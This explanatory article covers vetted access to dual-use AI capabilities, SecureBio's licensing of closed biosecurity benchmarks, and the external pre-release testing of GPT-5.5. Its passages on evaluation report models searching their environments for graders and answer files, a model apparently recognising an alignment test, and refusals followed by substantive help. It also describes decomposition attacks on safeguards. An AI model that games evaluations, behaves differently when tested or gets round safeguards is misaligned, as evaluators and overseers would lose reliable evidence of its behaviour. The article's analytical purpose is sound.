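# Screened access to AI capabilities and evaluations, and how users and uses are vetted

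## What is restricted, and the steps of a vetting process

Screened access means giving an AI capability, a dataset or a test only to people and organisations that pass a check. Some developers call it trusted access or managed access. They apply it mainly to dual-use capabilities, which are useful for protective or scientific work but could also be used to cause serious harm. Examples include finding weaknesses in software and advising on work with viruses. By late 2026, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic vetted customers for cybersecurity work, and similar arrangements existed for biologists, outside testers of AI models and users of sensitive biological data.

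OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to illustrate the difficulty. A program's owner types this in order to fix the program. An attacker who has obtained someone else's program can type the same words, so the wording doesn't show which of them is asking.

Biology has the same problem. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. Wybitul calls these grey-zone requests, because the harm depends on who is asking and why. A safeguard that works from the text alone will turn away some legitimate users and let some dangerous ones through. Letting dangerous users through also allows decomposition attacks, in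 which a user splits a plainly harmful request into ordinary-looking questions. Hardening a model against trick prompts does little to stop these attacks, since the individual questions contain no trick. Wybitul proposes refusing grey-zone requests by default and opening particular categories of knowledge to users who have proved something about themselves outside the conversation. The paper does not test this design, but the cybersecurity programmes of 2026 rest on much the same idea.

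### Early history, 2019 to 2022

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), but withheld it because it feared people would use it to generate deceptive and abusive text at scale. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company at first published only a much smaller version. In May 2019 it released a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners in the AI and security communities. OpenAI staged the release to give outsiders time to study each size before the next one appeared. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. In November 2019 OpenAI published the full model for anyone to download.

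With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI switched to giving customers access through an API, an interface to its own servers, instead of a copy of the model. OpenAI explained that a developer can hardly prevent misuse of an openly released model, as GPT-2 was, but can limit an API to approved customers and uses. Before an application built on GPT-3 could go live, OpenAI reviewed how open-ended and risky it was, who its end users were and how its maker planned to deal with misuse. In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list, crediting better safeguards, including a content filter. Developers in supported countries could then sign up and start experimenting immediately.

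Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) named and defined the approach, in which a developer offers controlled, arm's-length use of a system instead of distributing the system itself. The developer must restrict what users do and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. An open-weight model cannot meet the second condition, because anyone can download its parameters and run them. The programmes of 2026 keep the arm's-length arrangement and distinguish more finely between users.

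### A looser model, a specialised model or dataset, an evaluation

Some applicants want a general model with fewer safeguards. Approved customers of Daybreak, OpenAI's tiered cybersecurity programme, use the same general models as other customers but run into fewer blocks on legitimate but sensitive requests. OpenAI calls this reduced refusals.

Users cannot access a specialised model or dataset at all without approval. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber is open only to organisations in the higher Daybreak tier. If the recipient of a dataset takes away a copy, the owner cannot filter requests to use it, so preventing misuse depends almost entirely on the check beforehand and the contract.

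An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or will refuse to do, and the reasons to restrict access to one are less obvious. A demanding test of dangerous biological knowledge needs difficult questions and correct answers, and once experts have written and checked them, they may amount to a guide to the points where an amateur gets stuck. This makes the test an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Someone can also train an open-weight model on the questions and answers, then use the test score to check whether the training worked. The results of refusal tests are also sensitive, because a list of harmful requests that a named model answers shows where its safeguards fail.

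Secrecy also helps keep test scores accurate. A model that saw the test items in training can score well without having the ability being tested, so evaluators may keep a holdout set that they share with nobody. The need for secrecy varies by test, and a quiz on textbook facts reveals little sensitive information. SecureBio's biosecurity tests, which customers use under licence, are among the more sensitive.

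### Trained refusals and safety classifiers

Two mechanisms usually prevent a user from getting a dangerous answer, and approval does not necessarily affect both. The first is a trained refusal, the model's learned tendency to decline. For example, OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests to help steal credentials. The second is a safety classifier, a separate system that inspects requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it rates as dangerous. Users can often tell which mechanism was triggered. OpenAI explains to Daybreak customers that in a model-level refusal the model replies but declines to help, while a system-level measure blocks, slows or reroutes the request before it is complete.

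A provider can look up an account and apply a different classifier setting to it without changing the model. But refusals are trained into the model's parameters, which all its customers share. To loosen them for only some customers, the provider needs a differently trained version, or a model that responds to a trust signal that users cannot forge. Wybitul expects that building outside information into safety training would make the system more opaque and less modular than building it into classifiers. However, classifiers must be fast, so they are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit this gap.

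The model may thus refuse an approved customer's request after the classifier lets it through, or the classifier may block a request that the model would have answered. OpenAI warns that both can happen. Anthropic gives the same warning about permitted work under its *Cyber Verification Program* for security professionals.

A stricter option is to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model that unapproved users get. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calls separately trained models for different users the gold standard, but identifies their cost as the obstacle. Wybitul also objects to the cost, since a provider might have to maintain dozens of variants. The 2026 paper therefore tests a cheaper method called GRAM, which isolates dual-use capabilities within one training process. One experiment tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a harmless stand-in,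 the programming language Lisp. The largest model in the study had 5 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial system.

### From application to revocation

The order of steps is fairly similar across programmes. In OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company fills in an intake form, verifies its business with the outside firm Persona, waits for OpenAI's internal suitability check and, if approved, switches on access.

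Applicants describe themselves in the application. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work it plans and the account it expects to use. Anthropic accepts one application per organisation, which an owner or administrator of the account must submit. A competent attacker can convincingly describe a security team that doesn't exist, but the application still records a purpose that reviewers can compare with later evidence and conduct.

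The next step is an identity check, known as know-your-customer (KYC), a practice borrowed from banking. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* specifies a physical government photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and possibly a live selfie. Photocopies, digital IDs, student cards and employee badges do not count. For individual applicants to OpenAI's programme, the trade publication Biometric Update reports a government ID check, KYC checks and further signals such as device health. These checks can establish that a real person is behind the account and who that person is, but not what they intend to do, since someone with a valid passport and no record may still be planning an attack.

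Wybitul therefore gives ordinary identity checks a modest role. They leave an audit trail for investigators and deter some people, at a one-time cost of under two dollars per user. They also link real names to sensitive questions, which creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID images and that Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems but can view the records when necessary, for example in an appeal.

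Scale is also a problem. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that customer checks for training AI models typically concern large, identifiable customers with long computing jobs. Use of a finished model consists of many small requests, often generated by software. One check at the start has to cover all of them, even if the person using the model has changed since.

Affiliation ties the person to an institution. Anthropic asks organisations for a legal name, an address and a business registration number, and advises applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. Good evidence of affiliation shows that the organisation exists and can be held to account, but it does little to predict what a particular employee will do. Independent researchers have no institution to cite, and Wybitul notes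 that requiring certificates that are unavailable in some countries would shut out legitimate scientists there. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for biological requests that models should refuse, observes that verification by institutional affiliation exists in neighbouring fields but nobody has deployed it systematically for AI biosecurity.

Purpose screening checks what the applicant intends to do, whether that is legitimate, and whether the owner of the target has agreed. Anthropic requires an in-house red team, which attacks its own employer's systems to find weaknesses, to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. The team must also show professional certificates, public work or a redacted test report. A small testing firm can offer a recent statement of work or a client reference, along with other proofs. These documents make it credible that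 the applicant does this work for a living, but they describe past or typical jobs. The next request may involve a system that no client has authorised anyone to test.

A purpose stated in a prompt is much weaker evidence than one stated in an application, which comes with documents that the applicant did not write. Attackers have already posed as security professionals to a model, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Even so, *BioTIER* lists verifying intent, as opposed to identity, among the unsolved problems of graded access in biology. It would keep restrictions on the most dangerous pathogens even for verified researchers.

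The applicant's own security matters because anyone who steals an approved account also gets its access. Anthropic wants every approved organisation to attest that it uses multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity at login, and replaces its API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. For offensive work, it adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. OpenAI requires individuals to register a physical security key and checks the signed information the key supplies about its model. This check is stronger evidence than an organisation's attestation, but it covers less. Neither approach rules out an insider misusing their access or a colleague willingly lending out a login.

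Then the applicant accepts a contract. OpenAI's terms forbid dual-use activity that has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or exceeds it. They also forbid customers from reselling or passing on their access. Anthropic's terms let it remove anyone who serves outside customers without separate approval. An evaluation licence sets conditions on sharing, training and publication. Contracts give the provider a clear right to act and make honest customers careful, but they would do little to deter someone who is prepared to break into a power company.

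Approval alone often does not turn on access. OpenAI leaves the Daybreak controls off until the customer's administrator enables them for particular users or projects. In Codex, its coding tool, users who sign in through ChatGPT must also turn on a switch before making a request. Anthropic's API customers have to assign the access to a workspace other than the default one. These settings keep the sensitive capability away from staff who do not need it and from traffic from the customer's own clients. They can establish that a request came from an enabled account or carried an enabled key, but the provider has to trust the customer to control who uses those accounts and keys.

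Monitoring is the first step at which the provider can see how customers use the model instead of relying on what they promised. By default, Anthropic stores the requests and answers of everyone in its programme and has people review automated flags. Some organisations are exempt and may use zero data retention for internal work, which means that the provider does not store their requests and answers. OpenAI customers approved for Daybreak must request zero data retention separately. Stored records allow a reviewer to connect requests that each looked harmless, which is the obvious way to counter a decomposition attack. The records do not show what a customer did with an answer, and an ambiguous request can remain ambiguous after review.

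Renewal can also mean meeting new conditions. OpenAI gave individual members until 1 October 2026 to meet its security-key requirement or lose access. Members who later disable the required account protection can lose their approval, and must then repeat the identity check and reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI has also withdrawn Daybreak access from some individual users after finding a technical fault in its own verification process. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Withdrawal blocks future requests, but the customer keeps the answers, working exploits and files they already have.

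## SecureBio's licensing of biosecurity tests

SecureBio, a Boston-area non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, has written several tests of what AI models know about biology and has had to decide who may hold the questions and answers.

### From research project to licences

SecureBio at first planned to keep its questions from AI developers. In an undated FAQ for scientists who wrote questions for a test of practical laboratory skills, SecureBio said its main audience was government agencies and non-governmental organisations. It had talked to developers but did not plan to give them the underlying data. Donations and partnerships funded the work, and SecureBio did not intend to make money from the results. The FAQ does not name the test, but the description fits the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), whose first results SecureBio published in April 2025.

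Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, their review of the organisation's work in 2025, report that by the end of that year it had begun licensing evaluations to several frontier developers. They describe licensing as a more durable model because the tests inform real decisions instead of remaining academic work. They do not name the licensees. They list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as companies whose model reports or risk frameworks cite SecureBio's tests, but a company can cite a test that SecureBio ran for it without holding a licence. Grants still fund part of SecureBio's work. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving provided a multi-year grant, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, supported several smaller projects.

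SecureBio also has government customers. It won a biology research contract from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. The consortium will monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, in support of the EU's AI Act. Over three years, SecureBio is to fit existing tests such as the VCT into the Commission's assessment framework and write new ones for threats they don't cover. It will also measure how human experts do on the same questions and build software to run the tests routinely. A regulator that can run such tests depends less on what developers choose to report. The announcement does not give the contract's value or specify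 whether the Commission will hold the questions and answers itself.

### What the tests contain

The VCT measures whether a model can help a virologist whose experiment has gone wrong. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 contained an image. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

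In the multiple-response format, each question describes an experiment and offers four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. Guessing at random on a question with seven statements would succeed once in 128 attempts on average, so a score of 20% is well above chance.

Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to their own specialities. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the matched questions. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in pre-release testing, and SecureBio found that it outscored every virologist who had taken the test. SecureBio has since put all its scores on a public dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years. When it announced the dashboard, SecureBio reported that frontier models had passed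 the human baselines and were still improving.

Mueller and Donoughe list three further question sets as non-public. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with pathogens that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse. World-Class Biology (WCB) requires written answers that draw on knowledge few specialists have, and graders compare each answer with a list of points it must or must not contain.

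Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) has scores on all four question sets. Reflection AI compared its open-weight model, Beam, with twelve other models. For the VCT, it used the July 2026 revision and ran only the 107 of 279 questions that need no image.

| Test | Questions run | Human reference | Best open-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 200 | 33%, above the expert median | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
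| VCT, text only | 107 | 21.1%, expert score | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| HPCT | 100 | 31%, above the expert median | 61.0% (Beam) |
| WCB | 96 | 14%, above the mean for PhD-level biologists | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

On the MBCT and the HPCT, the experts answered only questions in their own fields, while the models answered every question. This if anything favours the experts, but all thirteen models beat the human reference on both tests. The models are open-weight, so screening a commercial provider's customers does not keep this level of knowledge from the public.

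*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests what a model can do with software tools. In three separate tasks, the model must design short DNA fragments that a laboratory could join into a longer sequence, disguise fragments from the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders, and program a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. Biologists with programming experience had up to five hours per task and averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.94, 0.78 and 1.00.

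The human scores probably understate what biologists can do. Only 9 to 13 biologists completed each task, and they had to write code for work they would normally do with a design program or by hand. Three models, including GPT-5.4, refused every attempt at the screening task, although the researchers had worded it to hide its purpose, so the test could not show how capable they were. To measure that, an evaluator needs a version without the safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

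### Three ways to supply a test

The owner of a test can publish it, give it to selected customers, or run it for them. Publishing it makes the questions and answers permanently available to everyone. Any scientist can then check the test for mistakes and repeat the measurement, but developers can also train on it, either deliberately or by collecting it with the rest of the web.

When the owner hands over the questions, the customer can run them on every version of an unreleased model without showing that model to an outsider. Reflection AI worked this way, running dated releases of the four question sets on its own systems. It used three AI models as a jury to mark the WCB answers against SecureBio's reference explanations and grading criteria, so it held the scoring material as well as the questions. SecureBio calls a test "non-public" when it is not on the open web, though a developer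 may have a complete copy.

SecureBio also runs some tests itself on behalf of developers and other interested parties. The developer receives overall statistics but no solutions, and it cannot tell which questions its model got wrong. It has to let an outside organisation use the model, sometimes before release. The questions are less well protected than the answers, because if the model runs on the developer's servers, every question passes through them. The developer could in principle record the questions unless the two sides have agreed otherwise.

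### Protections against leaks and training

SecureBio describes its safeguards in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, which builds on AEF-1, a shared standard for independent evaluators. One safeguard is a holdout set of test items that SecureBio does not share. SecureBio regularly runs models on these items and compares their scores with those on the rest of the test. A model that does much better on the shared items has probably seen them in training.

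The comparison works only if both sets are equally difficult and large enough. Suppose a model can answer half of all possible questions, the shared set has 100 questions, and the holdout set has 50. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of √(0.25/100 + 0.25/50), or about 9 percentage points. Chance would often produce gaps of 10 points, and only a gap of about 17 points or more would be significant at the usual 5% level, so a model that had memorised a handful of answers could go undetected. SecureBio does not give the sizes of its holdout sets in the statement. The method also would not detect a developer training its model on virology in general, since this would raise both scores.

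SecureBio also adds canary strings to its tests. A canary string is a distinctive sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else. If it turns up on a public website, or if a model can reproduce it, the file has probably leaked. Developers can also search their training data for the string and delete the documents that contain it. The string doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it or rewrites them.

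When SecureBio runs a test itself, it withholds the solutions and scoring information and reports only summary statistics, because a developer that knew the result for each question could adjust its model until particular answers improved. SecureBio cannot protect a test this way when a customer grades its own model, as Reflection AI did, because the customer needs the scoring information.

SecureBio also forbids firms to train on any part of its evaluations. It says its procedures would withstand harmful misuse even if a firm broke the contract. This is plausible when the firm never receives the solutions, but when it holds the full test, safety would depend on how hazardous the content is. The VCT omits overtly hazardous material and the MBCT covers routine methods, but the HPCT concentrates on the pathogens that most worry biosecurity experts.

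Finally, SecureBio reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use are inadequate. This is its only measure that does not depend on the customer's honesty or on detecting a breach later, because SecureBio can refuse a careless customer before sharing any material.

Evaluators also have to keep test answers out of any environment in which an AI agent can open files, because the agent may look for them. In Reflection AI's runs of ABC-Bench, Beam searched its working environment for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers. Another open-weight model, Inkling 1T, looked for hidden instructions and evaluation scripts. Neither found anything useful.

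### How SecureBio chooses customers

The published requirements for access are brief. In the FAQ, SecureBio promised access to the results for any organisation with a record of handling such datasets responsibly, and reserved the right to publish the test partially, conditionally or not at all. An unofficial, undated copy of the website for SecureBio's *Virology Capabilities Test* offers the dataset free to organisations with a record in biosecurity or AI safety, including model developers, universities and government agencies. Applicants send an email, and access is subject to export restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* similarly describes the VCT as available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

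A record of earlier work, like other evidence of affiliation, is hard for newcomers to supply. SecureBio does not appear to have published how it assesses such a record, whether it verifies individual employees, or how a rejected applicant could appeal. It also does not appear to have published the text or prices of its commercial licences. It is unclear whether the free terms for the original VCT extend to the 2026 revision or to the other tests.

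Licence fees could compromise an evaluator by giving it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it judges. SecureBio's rules address this risk for assessments. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs and sometimes accepts no money, discloses which applies, and never takes funding that depends on the results. The rules do not mention licence fees, so a reader of a SecureBio report would know who paid for that assessment but might not know whether the same company also licensed SecureBio's tests.

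### WMDP and the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is an openly published test that includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Researchers designed it largely to help develop unlearning, a set of methods for removing particular knowledge from a trained model. Its questions serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and are mostly theoretical, which makes them safer to publish but also easier. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored around 87%, compared with 60% for human experts. With scores this high, the test can no longer distinguish well between strong models.

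Even this open benchmark has a restricted part. Researchers testing an unlearning method need a collection of texts for the model to forget, and for biology that collection consists of scientific papers. SecureBio asks applicants for their name, email address, all institutional affiliations (or "N/A" if they have none) and the names of collaborators. It also asks academics to name a principal investigator. Applicants agree not to share the collection without permission, and SecureBio tells them to write in if nothing has arrived within 24 hours.

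The questions in the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark instead come without answers. Its makers include Nemesys Insights, a research firm that also belongs to the Commission consortium. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the benchmark's 1,010 open-ended prompts, which cover operational planning as well as biology. One version names specific bacteria and places, while two others leave blanks for the user to fill. Ackerman and colleagues argue that they can include pathogens from past weapons programmes because the file contains no correct answers. Other tests often substitute harmless relatives, even though a model's knowledge of the real agents may differ.

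Because there was no answer key, fifteen experts rated the responses for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them. About 88% of the responses reached the lower of two thresholds for accuracy. Only 10% reached the lower threshold for accuracy, completeness and danger together, and 1% reached the higher threshold for all three. A multiple-choice test would have shown mainly the high accuracy and missed that many answers were too incomplete to act on. But expert grading is slow and partly subjective. The researchers discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from the median, which makes the experts appear to agree more than they did.

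Developers could still train on the benchmark, although Ackerman and colleagues also claim that they cannot because the correct answers are not available online. A developer could hire experts to write answers, or could train its model to refuse these particular prompts and so appear safer than it is. Even with the answers removed, the benchmark's release was waiting for an information-hazard review, the Frontier Model Forum reported. The researchers also withheld the name of the model they had tested, because it seldom refused and they did not want to advertise this. SecureBio keeps its questions closed but publishes scores under the models' names, including overall scores for safeguards.

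### Can other scientists check a closed test?

Outsiders have to trust that a closed test's questions are sound. This matters for the VCT because its answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, yet individual virologists match the key only about a fifth of the time. SecureBio interprets this as evidence that models are unusually good at identifying the consensus of a field. A sceptic might instead suspect that some questions are ambiguous, or that the key reflects the habits of a few laboratories. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and wondered how to measure progress once expert answers are no longer a reliable standard. Independent virologists would need to read the disputed questions to decide who is right.

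Developers' reports have done little to make up for this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to know to interpret such tests. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any test, including a multiple-choice virology test from SecureBio. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) accept that some secrecy is legitimate but doubt that it explains every omission, since developers also leave out harmless facts such as the range of possible scores. They point out that developers have an incentive to test too little or report less than they find.

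Contamination, in which test questions end up in training data, justifies keeping the questions secret but not the methods. A report can describe the scoring, the settings and the human comparison group without revealing any questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends that developers also publish one example question, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed. Readers can learn the format from an example, but not how many of the other questions are faulty.

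Information hazard is a strong reason to keep ABC-Bench's screening task closed. Liu and colleagues published the task's scoring method and results but left its prompt out of their paper. The MBCT concerns everyday laboratory work, so contamination is a better reason to keep it closed than information hazard, which is a weak argument there.

SecureBio's third reply is that it publishes its own reports. It lets developers see them in advance and identify confidential business information, but does not let them remove unfavourable results. If it redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions. These rules make it hard for a developer to hide a bad score, but they do not help a reader who doubts SecureBio's own questions.

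Licensing partly answers the objection. Reflection AI could run SecureBio's tests on twelve models made by other companies, so it did not have to rely on anyone else's scores, and the academics and regulators who obtain the VCT can examine its answer key. But their number is limited, and a customer may have little reason to publish criticism of a test that makes its model look safe. A panel of independent virologists would answer much of the objection, at little risk, if it reviewed the full set and published an estimate of the error rate but none of the questions.

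Evaluators cannot easily settle the matter among themselves. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a forum for people who test biological capabilities in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, runs the forum with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, and SecureBio provides technical input. Members may discuss only public information, so they may not exchange unpublished questions or results. They plan a shared reporting template, which should show when two evaluators used different settings. As NTI acknowledges, better reporting cannot show that two tests measure the same thing.

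### What a high score says about risk

Ho and Berg consider the gap between answering questions and making a weapon the most serious problem, and opening the tests completely would not solve it. They rate the VCT as substantially more informative than WMDP because it targets practical knowledge that textbooks omit. They think a model that fails such a test probably adds little danger, but that passing doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, because a real project also requires manual skill, equipment, materials and repeated experiments.

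Sceptics of AI-assisted bioterrorism particularly stress two of these obstacles: skill that people learn only by doing, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg think the first objection is somewhat overstated, since practical knowledge also includes much that a person can put into words. They agree that existing tests barely address laboratory access.

Mueller and Donoughe concede that it is still unclear how test scores relate to real-world risk. The evidence since 2025 is mixed. Liu and colleagues tested the robot task in a laboratory, where OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the control programs and a human assistant reported any error messages to it. All three attempts produced correctly assembled DNA. The model did more than answer questions, but it was following a standard protocol with a commercial kit.

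Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3 as their only source. Both models score more than twice as high as human experts on the text questions of the VCT, yet 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material help, but the trial was too small to establish this and could easily have missed a model that helps one novice in twenty. It also had no group working without AI. The trial does show that a model can answer specialists' questions at expert level without enabling beginners to work like specialists, perhaps because beginners do not know what to ask.

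NTI argues that an evaluator who wants to infer a change in risk from a score has to specify who the attacker is, what path they would take and which obstacle on that path the model removes. A knowledge test adds little if the attacker's main obstacle is laboratory access. Developers must still decide about safeguards before this evidence exists. Ho and Berg found no strong proof that language models enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because the tests could no longer rule out the danger.

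## How outside evaluators were admitted to GPT-5.5 before release

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only with its developer's permission, so the developer screens the tester. It chooses the organisation, sets the dates and decides which safeguards to remove, and its contract may restrict what the tester publishes. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on these terms in April 2026.

### SecureBio's week with the model

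From 2 to 9 April, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its development. OpenAI switched off the biological content filter on its API throughout, so no separate system blocked SecureBio's questions, but the checkpoints themselves still refused some requests. OpenAI has sometimes given testers more access. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how specialists tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 with a helpful-only model, a version that answers any request, even a harmful one.

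SecureBio ran its four question sets on the later checkpoint. The last column of the table counts only the questions that each rival model did not refuse.

| Test | GPT-5.5 score | GPT-5.5 refusals | Models that scored higher, with their refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | none | none |
| MBCT | 56.2% | none | Claude Opus 4 (over half) |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4 (over 90%), GPT-5.4 (35%) |
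| WCB | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 (about 16% each) |

The checkpoint outscored every human expert on all four tests, except one who answered only two WCB questions. Its rank among AI models is less certain. Claude Opus 4 scored higher on HPCT, but that score covers less than a tenth of the test, and the questions it answered may have been easier than the ones it refused.

Refusals interfered more with the tasks that required software tools. On ABC-Bench, the checkpoint matched or beat GPT-5.4 in all three tasks but set no record. It wholly or partly refused in 23% of its attempts at the DNA-screening task. SecureBio also ran ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which a model plans and carries out a dual-use protein design project with specialised biological AI tools. The checkpoint refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining runs.

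After some of these refusals, the checkpoint still helped with the task. In ABLE's planning task, it stated a refusal in every run, but in many runs it then researched an "alternative" workflow that met many of the criteria for the original one. When asked to choose a design tool, it declined to recommend one but then listed several correct answers. An evaluator who counted only refusal statements would therefore have overestimated the model's safety.

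Three SecureBio biologists also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two checkpoints. The models usually discussed concepts but withheld practical detail, which SecureBio thought would hinder novices more than experienced scientists. They sometimes refused less firmly when given a harmless-sounding explanation. The models reasoned well about experiments, and the later checkpoint proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. However, it also misread some papers and defended its mistake until an expert pointed it out.

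SecureBio did not systematically try to break the safeguards, and said it did not know whether they would hold against a highly motivated user. It did not attribute this or any other gap to the short testing window, but its three people had only 22 hours in total, about seven each, while a determined attacker can spend months. More days would not have solved the refusal problem, because SecureBio needed a version without safety training for that. It also could not tell how reliably the finished product would refuse. On BioTIER's 542 prompts, the later checkpoint refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4, but the GPT-5.4 figure included the effect of safety classifiers, which OpenAI had turned off for this assessment.

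Deeper access can change a tester's conclusions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. The test implied that high scores might block the model's release or cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of these samples it found at least moderate signs that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. If the model did recognise the test, its correct answers are weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

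### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of evaluation organisations. Its founding members include SecureBio, the research institute RAND, and two non-profits that test AI models, METR and Transluce. In 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the conditions.

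**Sufficient access.** SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the planned product, with the same tools and safeguards, so that it can judge the product itself. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to learn what a user could obtain by defeating the safeguards. SecureBio discloses which versions it received. If it believes its access was too limited to assess a relevant aspect of the model's capability or safety, it says so in its public report.

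Under the conflict-of-interest rules, an evaluator must disclose who paid and any other relevant interests, accept no money that depends on the findings, and stay free of the developer's organisational and financial control. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in these rules. The AEF-1 checklist question covers evaluation staff who simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not those who recently left or are negotiating a job. The scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One example in the paper is a METR assessment of Anthropic in which an evaluator was discussing a job there, yet "No" was still the correct answer to the checklist question. The paper cites METR's disclosures, so METR apparently told its readers more than the checklist required.

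SecureBio chooses its methods, interprets the results and writes its own report. It publishes the report alongside the developer's account so that its findings don't appear only as a sentence or two in a company document.

Evaluators should report which tests they ran, with what tools and settings, on which version of the model, and for how long. SecureBio has also committed to saying which of its tests it keeps private and which it shares. These disclosures let readers of the GPT-5.5 report see that the comparison on BioTIER is uneven.

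A developer may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, such as protected intellectual property, but not unfavourable results. SecureBio also withholds information hazards, which it identifies with BioTIER or by consulting academics, civil society groups and governments. In its GPT-5.5 report, it replaced the aim of a protein design task with a placeholder but still showed that the model had refused and then answered.

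### What OpenAI's contracts allow

The contract clauses that OpenAI published in November 2025 give it much more control than AEF-1 would. A tester may publish non-commercial research only with OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes the tester's own work product, the terms of the agreement and all output from models that are not public on the proposed publication date. Output from a checkpoint that OpenAI never releases could therefore remain confidential after the finished model is on sale. One clause lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

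OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the clauses do not limit its approval to those grounds, so a tester who promises readers that the developer cannot hide bad results is partly relying on OpenAI not to block publication. OpenAI calls the clauses illustrative, and SecureBio's contract may differ. SecureBio published its own GPT-5.5 report, including the refusals that contained answers.

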